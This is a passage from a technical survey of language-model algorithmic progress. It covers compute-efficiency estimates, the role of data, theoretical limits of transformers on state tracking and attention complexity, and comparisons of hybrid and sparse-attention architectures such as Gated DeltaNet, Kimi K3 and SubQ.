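*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure algorithmic progress without running experiments. It uses the published results of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard test texts. It fits these results to a scaling law that includes a steady yearly improvement in how well models use parameters and data. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months.

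Compounded, that gives the often-quoted 22,000-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as covering 2012 to 2023, but the original calculation starts in 2014. Ho and colleagues warned that their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and that early researchers had probably never trained models large enough for such a gain to appear. They also cited scale dependence as a reason for caution.

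Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of 9.6 for the transformer alone, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The form of their model largely explains why this is so far below the factor of 352. They represented the transformer as a fixed percentage cut in the part of the loss above the floor, with the same exponents as older designs. A gain of that kind hardly changes with scale, and their estimate rose only from 8.4 at 10²² operations to 9.6 at 10²⁵. Versions of their overall model in which the exponents changed over time fitted almost as well, so the historical data weren't enough to determine whether progress had shifted the loss curve or changed its slope.

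Another widely used figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, which reports that the transformer beat a 2014 translation system on English to French with 61 times less compute. That figure also reflects three years of other improvements.

Gundlach and colleagues explain how much the choice of baseline can change such results. Their example is a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume that the mixture of experts is always worth a factor of 2. The gain over ordinary transformers is then the same every year, so algorithmic progress measured against them is zero. If the baseline is an LSTM instead, the same models improve by about 63% a year, even if nobody invents anything new, because each increase in compute widens the transformer's existing lead over the LSTM.

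Byrnes (2026) concludes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of this kind. One commenter on the post doubts this, because Ho and colleagues had models of different dates and sizes, so their method should have found no progress if later models had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute. The objection is fair in principle, but compute and publication date rose together in the data, as the commenter grants, which makes their effects hard to separate.

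Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis from August 2026, estimates how much algorithmic efficiency would have improved if compute had not grown. It uses the first version of the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues, which put the gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, and the halving time would have lengthened from about 7 months to about 13. Nearly all of that remaining gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

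More recent estimates disagree even more. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual fall for 2023 to 2025 by following the most efficient model to reach each capability level. A reply on the LessWrong copy of the post attributes the high figure mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so measuring from those models exaggerates later progress.

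A fast yearly rate is therefore poor evidence that a successor to the transformer has arrived. The same rate could come from an old invention with a larger budget, or from better data.

### Data and model design

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to isolate the contribution of data experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of the two. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The collections range from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit to far larger ones filtered with trained classifiers.

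Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss would have been misleading for models trained on different texts. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised the average score by 12.0 and better models raised it by 3.7. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores, so they hardly interacted.

All of these recipes used transformers, so the experiment doesn't test the value of replacing the transformer. Like the ablations, it shows single-digit gains at small scale from changes within the design, including the optimizer and training settings. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* makes a stronger case for data, arguing that better data "utterly dwarfed" most recent changes to models. Its exceptions are mainly new training stages, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. None of the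 controlled experiments here covers those stages.

Patel and Han think their figures understate the contribution of work on models. Much of that work made larger training runs possible by keeping the numbers inside the network from growing out of control or the chips from running out of memory. Small experiments don't measure that benefit. They also expect careful data filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study with a similar finding, in which training on unfiltered data worked best when there was enough compute.

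In a post, Byrnes credits the transformer with a huge improvement and estimates that all later changes to the core learning algorithm have brought perhaps a tenfold improvement since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes separately counts the methods that made long texts practical, engineering that gets more out of particular chips, better data, and new kinds of training.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73 of computing, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. These multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to be plausible and did not measure them, so the exercise shows only that the account could be true.

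The main objection on the same page is that Gundlach and colleagues tested just six of the more than forty innovations the field has produced. A commenter lists omitted techniques from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. DeepSeek-V3 divides its layers into 256 small experts and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on. It also compresses the stored keys and values, and learns to predict more than one token ahead. Kimi K2 used a version of Muon, a newer optimizer that the commenter thinks is worth a factor of 2 by itself.

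A member of the original team replied that these techniques matter but lie outside a study that ends in the first half of 2023. This answers the criticism of the paper, but Byrnes's post is more open to it, because it extends the account to 2026 and relies on guesses for the period after the study. Byrnes first put the gain after the transformer and the Chinchilla correction at 3 to 5, and raised it to 10 after the comments.

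A long list of techniques doesn't imply a large total gain, though. Several from DeepSeek and Kimi save memory or keep training stable and would not much reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss, and the retro transformer showed how much separate gains can shrink when combined. The commenter gives a figure only for Muon. The list does show that the finding of nearly equal slopes covers only the few components that Gundlach and colleagues tested.

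In another exchange in the comments, a commenter points out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute, with no obvious difference in algorithm to explain it. Byrnes answers that Gopher's training data contained about twenty times as much text from books. The models differ in both data and method, so we need experiments, not just published scores, to tell who is right.

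### Improvements that small experiments miss

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a transformative design may look modest at small scale, and that some designs might even do worse than their rivals until scaled up. Josephson gives the mild example of multi-query attention, which shares one set of keys and values among all the heads. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mostly on models too small to run short of memory, so it seemed to offer little. As models grew, it became important for running them at all.

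Mixture of experts may be a more serious case. Gundlach and colleagues assume a fixed gain of 2x, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. It is 7x at 10²² operations in one study and 20x at only 10²⁰ in the other. The estimates differ, but if the gain does grow with compute, then mixture of experts has also improved the slope while keeping attention.

In the most careful recent test, even smaller alterations changed the slope. For *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained several variants of the transformer with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations and found the best settings for each one separately.

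One of their changes divides the layers into three groups. Between groups, it rescales the running representation of the text and adds back the output of the first group, which keeps later layers from contributing less and less as the network gets deeper. This adds almost no computation, and the gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.12 to 1.25 across the range. Another change starts training with fewer layers and copies the middle ones partway through. With both changes, the gain rose from 1.30 to 1.55. Simply making the standard transformer deeper gave a constant gain of 1.08.

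To check the extrapolation, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model of 7.4 billion parameters with about eight times the compute of any run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 below the prediction. They put its gain at 1.8 and project 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations, the budget of a modern pretraining run. They extrapolate much less far than Gundlach and colleagues did, and at least the first step has been tested. The model also matched a version of GPT-3 on a benchmark with about a twentieth of the compute, but the two learned from different data, so the design may account for little of that gap.

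These changes technically count as breakthroughs because their advantage grows with compute, but the growth seems too small to justify the term. The gain from the growing model rises by about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute, while the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises by about 90%. The 9% rise is also close to the difference between the modern and retro transformers, which Gundlach and colleagues treated as negligible. The two papers measured effects of similar size, although they seem to disagree about whether changes within the transformer can affect its slope. A useful test for a successor must therefore measure how fast the advantage grows, since slight growth is apparently not rare.

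Tuning can determine whether a change of this size shows up. Chen and colleagues used the standard transformer's settings to train the variant that only rescales and adds back. Its loss in an eight-layer model rose by 0.0078, and the improvement in slope disappeared. They suggest that earlier studies of similar designs may have missed the effect because those studies did not tune each design for its own best scaling. A laboratory therefore learns very little if it tries a new architecture with its usual settings and sees no benefit.

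A design as far ahead as the transformer was would be harder to miss. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a terrible implementation of it would stand out, because it might be 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times. Larger experiments also make improvements that depend on scale easier to notice, and finding them takes less insight. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was already well ahead at under 30 million parameters, and its lead more than tripled between the two loss levels they compared.

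## What theory says transformers cannot compute

Theorists ask whether there are tasks that a design cannot do with any weights, so that no amount of training would help, while controlled experiments compare how efficiently two designs reach the same loss. The known proofs that transformers have such limits make assumptions about the network's arithmetic, assume texts of unlimited length, or depend on unproved conjectures. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted one of those conjectures.

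### A fixed number of layers

A transformer with 80 layers puts each token through 80 rounds of processing, however long the text is. An LSTM may have only two layers, but it processes tokens one after another, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this difference precise by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or a no. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows no faster than a power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

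With majority gates, a circuit can add up a long list of numbers in a fixed number of levels, and this kind of addition is most of what attention does. Each transformer layer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of levels of gates, and the whole stack to a circuit of constant depth. So in a single pass, the calculation that produces one token, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that each number inside the network is stored in a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the text's length, about enough to identify any position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precision far beyond anything practical, so more exact arithmetic would not remove it.

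TC⁰ still includes many problems, such as checking whether a text contains an even number of ones. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives an equivalent definition in logic, where the class contains whatever a single fixed formula can express using "for every position", "for some position", "for most positions" and some arithmetic on the position numbers.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups in a row hold the objects A, B, C, D and E. Someone swaps the first cup with the second, then the second with the third, then the first with the fourth. The arrangement goes from ABCDE to BACDE, then BCADE, then DCABE. Doing the first two swaps in the opposite order would give DABCE, so counting how often each swap occurs isn't enough to find the final arrangement.

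Researchers call this kind of task state tracking. According to *M²RNN* (2026), a paper on a new recurrent design, following chess moves or evaluating a program is at least as hard as following arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. That problem is among the hardest in NC¹, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Complexity theorists generally believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow the five cups through swap sequences of every length in a single pass.

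In theory, a transformer could keep track of four cups as they are rearranged. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealized transformer, whose attention goes only to the best-matching positions, can solve any tracking problem that breaks down into overwriting and counters that wrap round like the hours on a clock. The rearrangements of four cups break down into three counters that wrap at 2 and one that wraps at 3. The paper's construction needs eight layers per counter, or 32 in total. The rearrangements of five cups do not break down this way.

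The impossibility result also concerns models that must handle sequences of every length, while real models have a maximum length. Swaps can be combined in pairs. One round turns 64,000 swaps into 32,000 rearrangements, the next leaves 16,000, and after 16 rounds only one is left. A model with 80 layers would have five layers for each round, which may well be enough. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2025) argued more generally that such asymptotic results are hard to match to real networks, since even a shallow one now has hundreds of layers. So the theorem doesn't rule out much at the lengths people use, though it is unclear whether training would find a solution as roundabout as the pairwise one.

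### What written steps add, and what they cost

The limit applies to a single pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning makes many passes. If it writes down the new order of the cups after every swap, each pass only has to look up the latest order and apply the next swap. Each pass does a fixed amount of work, and the chain of computation gets longer with each line. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a number of reasoning steps proportional to the input's length is enough to solve every tracking problem with finitely many states, while a number that grows only with the logarithm of that length adds little to what a transformer can compute.

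So the model has to write about one step per swap. At ten tokens a step, 64,000 swaps take 640,000 tokens, which the model must produce one after another, without the parallel processing that made transformers efficient to train. Mistakes also carry forward. Unless it goes back and checks, a model that gets 9,999 out of 10,000 steps right has only about a 1 in 600 chance of completing 64,000 steps without a mistake.

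### State-space models and their successors

William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that many newer recurrent networks share the transformer's limit, even though a network that updates its state at every word seems well suited to this task. A state-space model is a recurrent network with a linear update, meaning that it multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds something that depends on the current word. Because the update is linear, a chip can combine updates in pairs instead of working through them in order.

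In many of these models, including Mamba, the best known, the matrix is diagonal, so each entry of the state is only multiplied by its own number and cannot move into another's place. Multiplying by these numbers in a different order also gives the same result, whereas the order of swaps matters. According to *M²RNN*, linear models whose matrices are diagonal or do not depend on the input have the same limit as transformers that write no intermediate steps.

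Gated DeltaNet, a later design, can escape it. Its state is a table S, and without the gate that makes old contents fade, its update is

new S = (I − β·k·kᵀ) × old S + β·k·vᵀ.

Here k determines which part of the table to change, v is the new content, β is the strength of the change, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything as it was. If k picks out one row and β is 1, the first term erases that row and the second writes v into it. When k is (1, −1)/√2 across two rows and v is zero, setting β to 1 replaces both rows with their average, so the information about which object was where is lost. Setting β to 2 swaps the rows in a single update, which versions that keep β between 0 and 1 can't do. Letting β go up to 2 gives the matrix a negative eigenvalue (a multiplier of −1 in one direction), which allows a network of fixed precision to solve any finite tracking problem.

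*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts state-tracking problems into four levels. A "yes" below means that for each problem at that level, some network of that design can solve it at every input length.

| Kind of update | Example | Ordinary attention, fixed precision | Idealized attention, precision growing with length | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
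| Setting a value once | let x = 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| Overwriting it | x = 4, later x = 2 | at most some | yes | yes |
| Changing it by its own value | x = x + 5 | no | yes | yes |
| Swapping two values | (x, y) = (y, x) | no | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | yes |

To test these predictions, the researchers built a benchmark, StateBench, and trained 275-million-parameter models on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. Gated DeltaNet solved the three easier levels perfectly on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. It also learned swaps at the training lengths, and the version with β up to 2 kept working on sequences roughly ten times as long. The transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths.

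The designs ranked as predicted, but two results were unexpected. Transformers eventually failed on longer sequences even at the easiest level, where theory puts no obstacle in their way. Gated DeltaNet with β up to 1 succeeded at the third level, although an earlier theorem had ruled out its doing even the simplest such task, telling an even count from an odd one. That theorem assumed exact arithmetic. With rounding to the nearest 25th, a suitable update sends the pair (9/25, 8/25) to (10/25, 7/25) and back, so rounding errors alone can track whether a count is odd or even. This construction shows that such a network exists, but the trained networks may have worked differently.

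Merrill and Sabharwal concluded in 2022 that any model trained at massive scale, transformer or not, would probably have limits like those they found in transformers, because training at that scale requires parallel processing. The trade-off between parallelism and computational power looks milder in Gated DeltaNet. Its updates are still linear, so they can be combined in pairs, and the number of rounds this takes grows only logarithmically with the length of the input.

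### A memory of fixed size

Recurrent designs also have a limit, and its proof doesn't depend on a conjecture. To repeat a text exactly, a network must end up in a different state for every text it might have to repeat, and a state of b bits can take only 2^b values. A random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so a million of them carry 17 million bits, or about 2 megabytes. A network with a smaller state will end up in the same state for some different texts, so it can't repeat them all correctly. Samy Jelassi and colleagues proved in 2024 that state-space models face this limit in copying. A transformer avoids it because its store of keys and values grows with the text. It can copy by finding where the last few tokens occurred earlier and writing the token that followed.

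Two megabytes is very little, though, compared with the 328 gigabytes that Llama-3-70B's cache takes up at a million tokens. Ordinary text is also more predictable than random tokens, so it needs less room. The counting argument therefore doesn't rule out a state far smaller than the cache. It leaves open the practical problem of compressing a text into such a state before the question arrives, while keeping every detail retrievable.

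A second result, from *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), is that transformers can find the most similar pair of documents in a large collection, but any replacement whose running time grows more slowly than the square of the input's length cannot. The proof assumes a popular conjecture about how fast certain problems can be solved. If the conjecture holds, a successor that saves compute in this way would lose some ability, though perhaps not one that many users need.

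### The cost of exact attention

*On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that no algorithm can compute attention in less than quadratic time unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. SETH holds, roughly, that no method of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be satisfied is much faster in general than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

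The proof goes through the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, is there a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same place? If SETH is true, answering this takes close to n² steps when the vectors are long enough. Duman Keles and colleagues convert it into the question whether some pair has at least t ones in common, and then let attention answer that. They use the vectors a of the first list as queries, the vectors b of the second, multiplied by a constant C, as keys, and 1 as every value. Before softmax divides by the total, the output for each query is

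sum over all b of e^(C·a·b).

If no pair has t ones in common, every sum is at most n·e^(C(t−1)). If one does, some sum is at least e^(Ct). With C = 2 ln n, the second bound is n times the first, so the n outputs show whether such a pair exists. A method that computed attention in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve Orthogonal Vectors about as fast. The running-time bound also covers ordinary softmax attention, even when the answer may be off by a fixed percentage. It requires query and key vectors whose length grows faster than the logarithm of n.

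SETH turned out to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently announced algorithms that handle formulas with clauses of any fixed size in

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)) steps,

as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis. The theorem of Duman Keles and colleagues remains true, but its condition no longer holds. Brunner and colleagues rescue many results on problems that take exponential time by basing them on an older hypothesis from 1990, which doesn't help with a bound of n².

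The middle of the proof still holds. A fast algorithm for Orthogonal Vectors would have refuted SETH, but Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the converse does not follow, so the refutation of SETH gives no such algorithm. The conjecture that the problem needs nearly n² steps is still open, and the claim that attention needs quadratic time now depends on it directly. Chukhin proves the conjecture for constant-depth circuits with AND and OR gates. This supports the general conjecture, but ordinary programs are far more powerful than such circuits.

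Attention can be computed in less than quadratic time when the vectors are short. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes about n^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1)) steps for n tokens and vectors of fixed length d, where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. That is nearly linear for two or three numbers per vector and n^1.5 for six or seven. Llama-3-70B's keys have 128 numbers, which makes the exponent about 1.97. At a million tokens, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of 1.5, but the constants and smaller terms that the formula leaves out would probably more than cancel the saving.

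So exact attention will probably stay effectively quadratic. But these are worst-case bounds, and a method that skips most comparisons can still work well on real texts. The bounds don't apply to designs without attention.

### From a single pass to an agent

A proof that transformers cannot compute something in one pass does not carry over to agents that use them. An agent runs its model thousands of times, keeps notes in files and has a command line. The repeated calls provide the sequential steps that one pass lacks, and the files provide memory that can grow. To follow a million swaps, the agent can write a ten-line program that finishes in about a second without mistakes. If its model is recurrent and has forgotten a passage, the agent can search the original file for it.

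The remaining problems are efficiency and reliability. An agent can write a program to track the cups because it knows that it is tracking cups. In a year of project emails, responsibility for a client may change hands twenty times through remarks such as "Anna will take over whatever Tom was doing", which nobody marks as updates to a variable. The agent could go through the emails again with a list, but only if it notices that it needs one. StateBench also examined short Python programs from a code-understanding test and counted the steps at which a changed value could alter the final output. In many programs nearly every step could, which is typical of the harder kinds of tracking. Code is the one case, though, where an agent can run the program instead of tracking the values itself.

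A transformer that is able to write out its steps also won't necessarily learn to do so. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer can teach this, but only with the right training data. On StateBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well at the two easier levels and fell to chance at the two harder ones once the problems reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. The TC⁰ limit doesn't apply to a model that can write out its steps, so it can't explain these failures alone. More likely, the models wrote too few steps or made mistakes in them.

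These theorems also don't concern choosing subgoals or learning on the job, two of the three things that make work open-ended. They are weak evidence that agents need a successor to the transformer.

### Tests for a new design

The theory is more useful for spotting a successor, because it identifies two tasks on which a better design should outperform the transformer before general benchmark scores improve. One is to follow swaps over sequences far longer than those in training, and the other is to repeat or look up arbitrary passages in a long text. The model has to answer in a single pass, since written steps or tools would hide the difference. A transformer should do well at recall and badly at swaps, while a recurrent network with a suitable update should do the opposite. A design that did well at both, with compute that grew more slowly than the square of the input length, would be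 worth a close look. These tests take little compute. By the usual estimates, training one of the 275-million-parameter models took about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than half of what the larger transformer of 2017 used.

A model that can learn a task when trained specially for it may not learn it from ordinary pretraining. StateBench also tested two ordinarily pretrained models of 7 billion parameters: Olmo 3, a transformer, and a hybrid version with Gated DeltaNet layers, which can in theory follow any sequence of swaps. Both scored about 90% on overwriting, but neither did better than chance on swaps at any length.

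Performance also depended on how a problem was worded. The researchers put each problem into six forms, such as program code, spreadsheet cells and people moving between rooms, and small models that were nearly perfect on one form scored close to chance on another. A much stronger sign of a successor would be a model trained only on ordinary pretraining text that could follow long sequences of swaps in all six forms without writing out intermediate steps.

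## Rival architectures: what has been built and how it compares

Most serious rivals to the standard transformer try to reduce the computation and memory that attention requires. They replace attention with a recurrent state of fixed size, keep it in only a few layers, or have each token attend to fewer others. A smaller group changes what the model learns to predict, or lets part of the network change during use. The evidence is uneven, ranging from matched training runs on trillions of tokens to a company's own scores for a mechanism it keeps secret.

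### State-space models

The best-known design without attention is Mamba, a state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in December 2023. Like an LSTM, it multiplies each number in its state by one factor and the new input by another, then adds the results. It recomputes both factors for every token, so it can leave the state almost unchanged at a filler word. Earlier state-space models used the same factors for every token, so they couldn't retain information selectively.

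In 2024, Nvidia researchers compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. A pure Mamba-2 model, the successor to Mamba, did about as well as a transformer on many benchmarks but did worse on tasks that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with attention in 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard benchmarks, by 2.65 points on average.

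A pure state-space model would be a successor to the transformer in the strict sense, and it would be faster and use less memory. But most developers of large models use state-space layers only in hybrids because of the recall problem, which theory predicts for any state of fixed size.

### Hybrids

Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from February 2026, has full attention in one layer of four and Gated DeltaNet in the other three. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot used the same proportion in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from 2025, but with a refined recurrent layer called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). As *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), another laboratory's model report, explains, a KDA layer looks up the value that its state holds for the current key, compares it with the new value, and writes in the difference. This is the Gated DeltaNet update with the factor that fades old contents,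 a, written out:

new S = (I − β·k·kᵀ) × (a × old S) + β·k·vᵀ.

In Gated DeltaNet, a is one number for each head, so everything in that head's table fades at the same rate. KDA has a separate number for each row. After ten tokens, a row with a = 0.99 holds 90% of its contents, while a row with a = 0.5 holds 0.1%. Some rows can therefore keep a character's name while others quickly lose details of the last sentence. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

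Those tests compare two hybrids with each other. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the best test of a hybrid against a transformer. It compares two models of 7 billion parameters, each trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens. The baseline, Olmo 3, has full attention in a quarter of its layers. The rest use sliding-window attention, which reaches back only 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet, and the researchers kept nearly everything else the same.

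The hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. The two models use about the same compute per token, so these are compute-equivalent gains of roughly 1.5x and 2x. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code, scoring 17.1 to Olmo 3's 19.6. It scored higher on code after a further training stage, but the two models differed in data and batch size during that stage, so the pretraining comparison is better controlled.

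On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Changing how the hybrid handles word positions raised its score to 85.0. The change of layers alone therefore accounts for 6 points, less than half of the 14-point gain that the paper highlights. The memory saving is clearer, since a Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte regardless of text length, compared with 16 megabytes for a sliding-window layer.

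Merrill and colleagues also tested whether the advantage grows with scale. They trained smaller models of up to about a billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor. The exponents for the two designs were statistically indistinguishable. With both exponents held at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. Raising the ratio of the two to the power 1/0.22 gives 1.77, so for the same contribution to the loss the hybrid needs about 1.8 times less data at any scale.

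The paper also projects that the saving in tokens will grow from 1.3-fold at a billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. This projection is weaker because it relies on separately fitted exponents whose differences fall within the margin of error. By the standard formula αβ/(α + β), loss falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.111 for the hybrid and 0.115 for the transformer. The hybrid's curve is therefore no steeper, and the projected growth comes from different estimates of the loss floor. Moonshot's own matched test of Kimi Linear in 2025 found a smaller gain of about 1.16-fold over full attention, and hybrids are incremental progress when judged by scaling.

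Hybrids do better by the other measure, whether a design makes new tasks learnable. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to follow a series of changes to pointers and then use one of them to look up a bit in a list, which combines state tracking with recall. The transformer and the pure recurrent model got worse as the task grew, while the hybrid stayed almost perfect. The hybrid's accuracy fell to 57%, close to guessing, without the setting that lets a recurrent layer swap two values in one update. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear leave that setting out. Even Olmo Hybrid, which has it, did not learn to follow swaps from ordinary pretraining, so the extra power has not yet appeared in general use.

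### The strongest open-weight models

Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is essentially Kimi Linear scaled up from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. It has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers, so its cache of keys and values is about a quarter the size it would be if every layer used full attention. Moonshot reports on its model website (Kimi, 2026) that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, K2, but this figure combines changes in architecture, data and training. Moonshot also conceded that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

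In November, Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which ranked first among open-weight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index on 3 December. It keeps the 69 KDA layers, but its other 24 layers use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which attends to a selection of earlier tokens. Other developers chose differently, as the entries in Raschka's *Blog and Notes* show:

| Open-weight model | How its layers carry information through the text |
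|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | KDA, with sparse attention in about a quarter of layers |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | KDA with sparse attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mamba-2 with some attention layers |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | attention, partly over a sliding window |
| Amazon Ergo 1.1T | attention, partly over a sliding window |
| MiniMax M2 | full attention in every layer |

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that among seven hybrids from 2026, the median share of layers with attention over the whole text is one quarter. In K3, which came out after the paper's prediction was registered, the share is 25.8%. A quarter may be close to the best proportion, or developers may have copied a ratio that worked. K3, for instance, took its layout from Kimi Linear. Some models depart from this ratio, such as Ling-2.6-flash, which uses one attention layer for every seven linear ones, according to *Foundation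 Model Engineering*, an online textbook.

MiniMax's M1 model was a hybrid of the two kinds of layer, but its successor, M2, uses full attention throughout. According to Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, MiniMax's experimental hybrids matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse at larger scale on reasoning that linked several facts. The software for serving hybrids was also less mature. The researchers work for Subquadratic, which sells a competing design, but the case still suggests that average scores can hide a loss of recall. K3, a hybrid, nonetheless comes close to the frontier, though nobody has published a matched comparison at anything near its size.

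Developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish parameter counts, layer layouts or attention types, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 is a hybrid. Open-weight models are therefore a biased sample of the architectures in use, and a successor could already be in commercial use without public evidence of it. In September 2026, Raschka wrote about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in connection with looped transformers, which run the same block of layers several times, like the Universal Transformer of 2018.

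### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

Sparse attention keeps the stored tokens but attends to fewer of them. In DeepSeek's version, a small scoring network called the indexer compares the current token with every earlier one, using short vectors and arithmetic that takes little compute. Ordinary attention then runs over only the highest-scoring positions. Raschka reports a limit of 2,048 positions per token in K3.1 Pro.

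In a text of a million tokens, full attention scores about 500 billion pairs of tokens per head in each layer. The sparse version attends to about 2 billion, but its indexer must still score all 500 billion to choose them. The indexer needs much less compute per pair, so the saving is large in practice, but doubling the text still quadruples the indexer's work. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that beyond about 52,000 tokens the indexer takes more compute than the sparse attention itself.

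DeepSeek roughly halved its prices after adopting sparse attention and reported little loss of quality, according to Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?*. The design changes one component of the transformer. It makes the model faster but doesn't reduce how much it has to store, because the model must keep every token available in case the indexer selects it later.

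### SubQ: a linear-cost claim and its tests

In May 2026 Subquadratic, a startup in Miami, announced SubQ, a model that it said had solved the quadratic growth of attention's compute with text length. SoylentNews's report of the launch lists a window of 12 million tokens, attention 52 times faster than dense attention at a million tokens, and 92.1% accuracy in finding a single fact, or needle, at 12 million tokens. The company said that its mechanism, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), avoids DeepSeek's remaining problem because the compute needed to select tokens also grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

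Subquadratic has not explained how SSA selects the positions each token attends to, but the figures in its technical report work out to about 16,000 positions per token at all four context lengths. Compared with dense attention, SSA cuts computation by a factor of 2.1 at 32,000 tokens, 8 at 128,000 and 64.5 at a million, and at 12 million it attends to 0.13% of pairs. With a fixed number of positions per token, the computation for the attention itself grows linearly with context length. The hard part is choosing the right 16,000 positions out of 12 million without scoring them all.

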